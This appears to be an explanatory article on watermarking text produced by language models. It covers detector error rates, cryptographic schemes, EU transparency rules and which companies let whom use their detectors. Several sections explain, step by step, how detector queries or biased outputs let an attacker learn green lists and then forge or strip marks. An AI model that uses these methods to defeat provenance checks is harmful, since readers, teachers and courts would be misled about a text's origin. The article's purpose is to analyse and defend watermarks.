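A stricter cut-off makes a positive result much more convincing, but the detector then misses almost half of the marked passages. The stricter cut-off is probably still the better choice where a false accusation could end a student's degree.

Checking for several companies' watermarks makes false alarms more common. Each detector looks for only one provider's watermark, so a teacher who didn't know which model a student might have used would have to try them all. With three independent detectors, each with a 1% false alarm rate, about 3% of essays without a watermark would be flagged by at least one. If one essay in a hundred carried any of the three watermarks, only about 21% of flagged essays would be watermarked.

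## What changes when outsiders can query the detector or forge the mark?

The definition of undetectability lets an observer send the model any number of prompts but not see a detector's results. A teacher who checks an essay does see them, as does a student with access to the same tool, and the proofs of undetectability don't cover what either can learn from those results. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* therefore defines a second property, faithfulness, in which the attacker can query both the model and the detector.

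### What the detector's answers give away

Access to the detector makes a watermark easier to remove. Someone who rewrites a marked text normally has to guess when the mark is gone, but with a detector they can keep editing until it no longer finds the mark. Huang and colleagues, who designed a watermark with limited detection keys, give the example of an influencer who does this with AI-written medical or financial advice.

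The detector's output can also reveal the secret pattern. Suppose a green-list scheme seeds each list with the one preceding token, and the detector reports the number of green tokens. An attacker can submit a text several times with different last words. Each word that raises the count is on the green list for the preceding word. A detector that returns only yes or no reveals almost as much. The attacker replaces words in a marked text until the detector only just stops flagging it, then tries different last words. Any word that makes the detector flag the text again is green.

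This is enough to forge a mark. Suppose a forger wants to write a 200-token message and has two acceptable words to choose from at 100 of the positions. Working from left to right, the forger tests both words and keeps a green one if either is green. If half the vocabulary is green, at least one of the two words will be green about three-quarters of the time. The finished message will have about 75 green tokens at those positions and 50 at the others, for a total of 125. That is 3.5 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text, so the message would usually pass even a detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate. The forger needs about 200 queries and can do this without learning the key. Luan and colleagues tested a construction that uses detector feedback in a similar way, and it produced passing texts for all three green-list detectors they evaluated.

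### What a secure cipher protects

If the scheme uses a secure pseudorandom function (PRF), these queries don't reveal the key or let an attacker predict a word's colour in a context they have not tested. But a forger needs only the colours of the words in one message, and when the seed context is short, the same combinations of context and word recur often.

A biased scheme reveals these colours even without a detector. In the earlier example, "river" and "lake" were equally likely, and the green list raised the probability of the green word to 88%. An outsider who collects 20 choices from the same context and picks the more frequent word will fail to identify the green one in only about one case in 30,000. The outsider learns the colours of these two words without learning the cipher's key. Jovanović and colleagues found in 2024 that outsiders can learn such patterns from a model's outputs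 and use them to forge or remove marks. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) cites their attack among several practical ones.

A longer seed context makes the watermark harder for a forger to learn. With a vocabulary of 2¹⁷ tokens, there are 2¹⁷ possible one-token contexts and 2⁶⁸ possible four-token contexts, so a forger's message will mostly contain four-token contexts that the forger has never seen. A longer context also makes the watermark less robust, because each edit disrupts more positions.

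An undetectable scheme has no bias for outsiders to measure, but its detector can still leak secrets. Take a pseudorandom code (PRC) based on parity checks, and suppose the detector reports how many checks hold. An attacker with a marked codeword flips bit 5 alone, then bit 9 alone, then both. Flipping one bit reverses the result of every check that contains it, but flipping both bits doesn't change the result of a check that contains both. If no check contains both bits, the change in the count from flipping both equals the sum of the two separate changes. If exactly one check contains both, the change differs from that sum by two. A codeword of 16,384 bits has about 134 million pairs, which a computer can easily test if the detector allows that many queries.

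### Codes that remain secure under queries

Early proofs for pseudorandom codes assumed that the errors in a codeword don't depend on earlier codewords. A real attacker may have seen thousands of marked responses. Alrabiah and colleagues prove that a slightly modified version of Christ and Gunn's parity-check code also withstands this attacker, as Cohen and colleagues had conjectured. They then define stronger guarantees that cover attackers who can also query the detector.

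| What the attacker has | Guarantee | Share of changed bits tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Codewords, or even the encoding key | Adaptive robustness | Any share below 1/2 to detect a mark, or below 1/4 to read a one-bit message |
| Codewords and detector answers | Ideal security | Any share below 1/4 |
| The encoding key and detector answers | CCA security | Some fixed share |

The limit of 1/4 applies when the code carries a message. Codewords for the messages 0 and 1 differ in about half their positions. An attacker can build a string that keeps the bits they share and takes half of the remaining bits from each. This string differs from each codeword in about a quarter of its bits, so no decoder can tell whether its message should be 0 or 1.

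Ideal security compares the real code with an imaginary device that keeps a list. When someone requests a codeword, the device flips fair coins, returns the result and adds it to the list. When someone submits a string to the detector, the device answers yes if the string is close enough to an entry on the list, and otherwise no. A code has ideal security if no efficient attacker can distinguish it from this device, even by choosing each query in the light of earlier answers. (The latest defence for image watermarks has a proof only for attackers who choose all their queries in advance.)

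This definition makes detector queries useless for learning the key. An attacker can work out how far a new string is from each codeword they have received, and so can predict the device's answer, except in the negligible case where the string happens to be close to a codeword that someone else received. Under ideal security, the real detector gives the same answers, so the attacker learns nothing new. The attacker also cannot forge a mark on a string that is far from every codeword, because the device would reject it.

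Alrabiah and colleagues show how to turn any adaptively robust code for one-bit messages into an ideal one that tolerates the same share of errors. The conversion uses a pseudorandom function, which adds no new assumption because pseudorandom functions exist if pseudorandom codes do. The resulting code is secure if learning parity with noise resists attacks that take about 2^√λ steps, where λ is the security parameter. The version with a public encoding key also needs a random oracle, which no real hash function can fully provide.

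These guarantees cover substituted bits but not inserted or deleted words, so they suit images better than text. About 10% of the signs recovered from an unedited image are wrong, so an attacker can flip about another 15% before the total reaches 1/4. In text, Liu and Sakzad measured error rates of around 40% before any editing, which is already too high unless the generator skips the more predictable choices.

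*Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* extends the imaginary list to a ledger of every prompt and response, with a fixed rule that determines from the ledger whether a text counts as the provider's. A watermark is faithful if no efficient attacker with access to the model and the detector can find a text on which the detector and the rule differ. A false alarm is then a text that the detector attributes to the provider but the rule does not, whether or not its writer has read the model's output.

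The same paper shows that ideal codes are faithful for a model in which every bit is a fair coin flip, like the "river" and "lake" model. This result does not automatically apply to a real language model, where the detector can recover only a noisy version of the codeword.

### A genuine mark on a false sentence

Even a detector that works correctly can find the mark in a sentence the model never wrote, because a mark that survives small edits also survives harmful ones, such as deleting "not" from a drug warning.

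A forger can also insert longer passages that usually leave the mark detectable, without having the key, access to the detector or any knowledge of the pattern. OpenAI's detector finds the mark in about 95% of 400-token texts on psychology. Suppose a forger adds a defamatory 20-token sentence to such a text, which also disrupts the seed context of the next four tokens. By the bell-curve calculation from the previous section, the detection rate falls only to about 93%.

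Besides running the strict second check that Zhao and colleagues recommend, a provider could show which parts of a text carry the mark. This would expose the added sentence in the example but not a deleted "not", because the deletion changes too few tokens for a statistical test to detect.

### Signatures that anyone can check

People who want to check a text for a secret-key watermark must rely on the provider. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues object to this on two grounds in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*. A patient may not want to send a medical summary to the provider to find out whether a model wrote it. And if someone accuses the provider in court of generating a harmful text, the provider should not be the one to say whether the text carries its mark. Publishing the secret key would solve both problems but would let anyone put the mark on any text.

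Their scheme instead hides a digital signature in the text:

1. The generator writes an opening passage in the usual way and computes two hashes of it, h₁ and h₂. (A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if the text changes.)
2. It signs h₁ with the private key, adds error correction and XORs the result with h₂, which makes the bits look random.
3. It hides one bit in each of the following blocks of tokens by redrawing the block until the block's own hash equals the required bit. This takes two attempts on average.

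The detector repeats the hashes, reads the hidden bits and checks the signature with the public key. It doesn't need the model or any secret.

The error correction allows for blocks where the model has no choice. After "Tyrannosaurus", for example, the next word is almost certainly "Rex", so redrawing it will not change the hash. The generator can accept the wrong bit there, and the detector corrects it later.

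A common type of signature is 512 bits long, so if each bit takes a four-token block, the signature would fill 2,048 tokens, and error correction would add more. Shorter signatures and blocks reduce the total, but Luan and colleagues say that such schemes often still need hundreds of tokens, which rules out many short answers.

It is also fragile, because changing one word of the opening passage changes h₁, and the signature no longer matches. Inserting a word after that passage shifts the blocks that follow. Fairoze and colleagues guarantee detection only if a long enough stretch of the text survives intact.

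In return, forging becomes much harder. Any text that passes must contain a long stretch copied exactly from the provider's output, so a forger cannot delete a "not" from that stretch. They can still put a false sentence before or after it, so a careful detector would report where the signed part begins and ends.

The watermark is undetectable only to people without the public key. Anyone can obtain this key, so undetectability here protects the quality of the text but does not keep the mark secret.

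### Checking a text without showing it

*VOW*, the green-list scheme by Luan and colleagues, keeps the key secret and also hides the text from the company that holds the key. To check a text, an auditor needs each token's colour in its context, a colour that depends on a keyed function. The auditor disguises each input before sending it to the company, which applies its key. The auditor then removes the disguise from the result.

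In a small example, all numbers are remainders after division by 23, so the powers of 4 repeat every 11 steps.

1. The auditor converts a token and its context to the number 4, picks the secret number 5, and sends 4⁵ = 1,024, which leaves 12.
2. The service, whose key is 3, returns 12³ = 1,728, which leaves 3.
3. The auditor raises this to the ninth power, which cancels the 5 because 5 × 9 = 45 leaves 1 after division by 11. The result is 3⁹ = 19,683, which leaves 18.

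Applying the service's key directly to 4 gives the same number, since 4³ = 64 also leaves a remainder of 18. The service has seen only 12, which could have come from any input if the auditor had chosen a different secret number. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work out the key from the exchange. The auditor hashes each result to find the colour, counts the green tokens and runs the statistical test locally. The service learns how many inputs the auditor sent but nothing else about the text.

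The service also has to prove that it used the right key. Before marking any text, the provider signs and publishes a record that fixes the key, the detector's rules and the kinds of output it promises to mark, without revealing the key. Each reply includes a proof that the results are consistent with this record. The service can still refuse to answer, but a wrong answer will fail the check. An outside reviewer can later verify the result from the text and the saved exchange, without the provider's help.

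This openness makes forging easier. The auditor learns the colour of every token tested, which the forger in the earlier example had to infer from changes in a score. The provider cannot check the queries for signs of forgery because it cannot read them. Luan and colleagues therefore say that a positive result is evidence of a text's origin only if whoever produced the text did not use the detector to assemble it. They designed VOW for organisations that check their own documents, where this is a reasonable assumption.

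### Keys that work only on some texts

A provider could also give trusted people their own detection keys, but Huang and colleagues point out that a key that works on everything can be misused. A compliance officer authorized to check published reports could also test private drafts, and a stranger could scan someone's posts to learn which topics they ask a model about.

One proposal is to issue keys that work only on texts with certain attributes, such as a subject area or a course number. It uses a constrained pseudorandom function (PRF), whose owner can hand out keys that compute the function on some inputs but not on others. A simple version is a tree with the master key at its root, where a public procedure expands each key into two new keys, one for each branch. Someone who receives the key for the "medicine" branch can compute everything below it but nothing on the "law" branch. In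 the watermark, the function's value for an attribute supplies the secrets for a pseudorandom code. The holder of the medicine key cannot distinguish a marked text about law from an unmarked one.

At a conference, for example, each area chair could check submissions in their own area, but authors could not check any. If a chair's key leaked, marks in other areas would stay hidden. The chair could still help an author remove the mark from a submission in that area, which the scheme does not try to prevent.

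It also depends on a classifier that assigns the attributes. Small edits must not change a text's attribute, or the detector will use the wrong part of the key. The generator needs the attribute before it writes the marked text, so two answers to the same prompt must almost always have the same attribute. This is plausible for a clearly medical question but may fail for a prompt on the boundary between medicine and law.

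### What do the EU rules require?

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format and to make them "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The duty does not apply to systems that only assist with standard editing.

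The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, drafted by independent experts and published on 10 June 2026, describes how providers can meet these requirements. The Act's duty applies from 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The Code is voluntary and adds no obligations to the Act. According to Anthropic, it had about 190 signatories in August.

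Signatories must offer a way to detect their marks. Several organisations have summarised the terms:

- Detection must in principle be free. The law firm Freshfields notes an exception for providers with fewer than a million monthly users and substantial detection costs, who may charge a fee, according to another firm, Slaughter and May.
- The tools must run on servers in the EU or on the user's own equipment, as Freshfields explains.
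- To let others check for marks, a provider can publish a specification, supply software or offer a free online service, according to the media standards body IPTC.
- Less reliable methods, including watermark detection in free-form text, are for specialists only, according to the law firm PLMJ.

Article 50(2) requires detection to be possible, but it does not require that everyone be able to detect the mark on their own. A provider may therefore use a watermark that is undetectable without a key, as long as it offers a detector. The Article does not require this undetectability. It also does not cover the mark's effect on quality, although preserving quality is the main reason to want undetectability.

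The risks depend on how the provider makes detection available. If a published specification or a downloadable program contains the secret key, anyone can recognise the mark and many people can forge it. An online service keeps the key secret but answers queries, which the basic definition of undetectability does not cover. Luan and colleagues observe that a duty to make keyed marks detectable is in practice a duty to run such a service. Ideal codes and VOW address different parts of this problem, but no published scheme appears to combine undetectability, private checking and resistance to queries for ordinary text.

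Restricting text detection to specialists reduces the number of people who can attack the detector, but it also means the law gives ordinary readers of a suspicious text little direct help. Byrne reports that Aaronson was nevertheless "gratified" that the law passed. California's rules are similar. According to Luan and colleagues, they require large providers to offer a free public detector for images, video and audio, but not for text.

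### Who may use the detectors?

| Company | Who can check text | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Eligible organisations, including regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, and some businesses checking their own output | Access follows its commitments under EU law |
| OpenAI | Researchers and expert organisations that it approves case by case | Missed watermarks and false positives |
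| Google | Users of a portal that Google runs, who must upload the text | None apparent in its public material |

Anthropic calls its detector a private preview and plans to widen access. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detector shows only whether it finds a mark and does not identify the user or reveal the conversation. Google has published code for its text watermark (InfoQ, 2026), but the code cannot detect Gemini's mark without Google's keys.

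OpenAI's stated reason for limiting access to the detector concerns honest mistakes, and Anthropic's concerns compliance. Neither company mentions forgers who might learn from the detector's answers, although limiting access helps against them too. The forger in the earlier example needed about 200 queries for one message, so an approved user could supply enough answers unless the company also limited and monitored requests. Limiting access doesn't stop outsiders from learning patterns from the model's responses or inserting sentences into genuine output.

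OpenAI has accepted the risk of public queries for images. Its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) introduced a tool that lets anyone check an uploaded image for signed metadata or a SynthID watermark, and the tool has since expanded to audio. Someone who wants to remove a watermark from an image can therefore keep editing and uploading the image until the tool no longer detects the watermark.

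### What does a result prove?

A positive result from a company's text detector means the company's model probably chose many of the words. It does not show who prompted the model, how much a person contributed or whether anyone changed the text afterwards. Anthropic says that even a translation by Claude carries its mark, because Claude chooses every word.

A negative result proves much less, because the text may be short, factual or heavily edited, or may come from an older model or another company's. Anthropic warns that its key can't confirm that a person wrote a text. OpenAI likewise draws no firm conclusion about an image when its tool finds nothing.

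The cryptographic schemes support more precise conclusions, provided that their assumptions hold.

| Detector | Meaning of a positive result | Meaning of a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Company's text detector | The model probably chose many of the words | Very little |
| Ideal code, applied to codewords | The string is close to one that the provider issued | The string is not close to any that the provider issued |
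| Embedded signature | One long stretch is exactly as the provider issued it | No such stretch survives intact |
| VOW | As for the company's detector, and the service used the key it committed to | Very little, though the service did not hide a mark |

A detection result is also more useful in a dispute if others can check it. Under the Code, according to PLMJ, a provider can export a result with a digital signature, a hash of the content and the time. The signature proves what the provider answered about a particular text, so neither side can alter the answer later, but it doesn't prove that the answer was correct. VOW's proof shows that the service applied the committed key correctly. Fairoze and colleagues let each side run the detector itself, so neither has to rely on the provider's answer.
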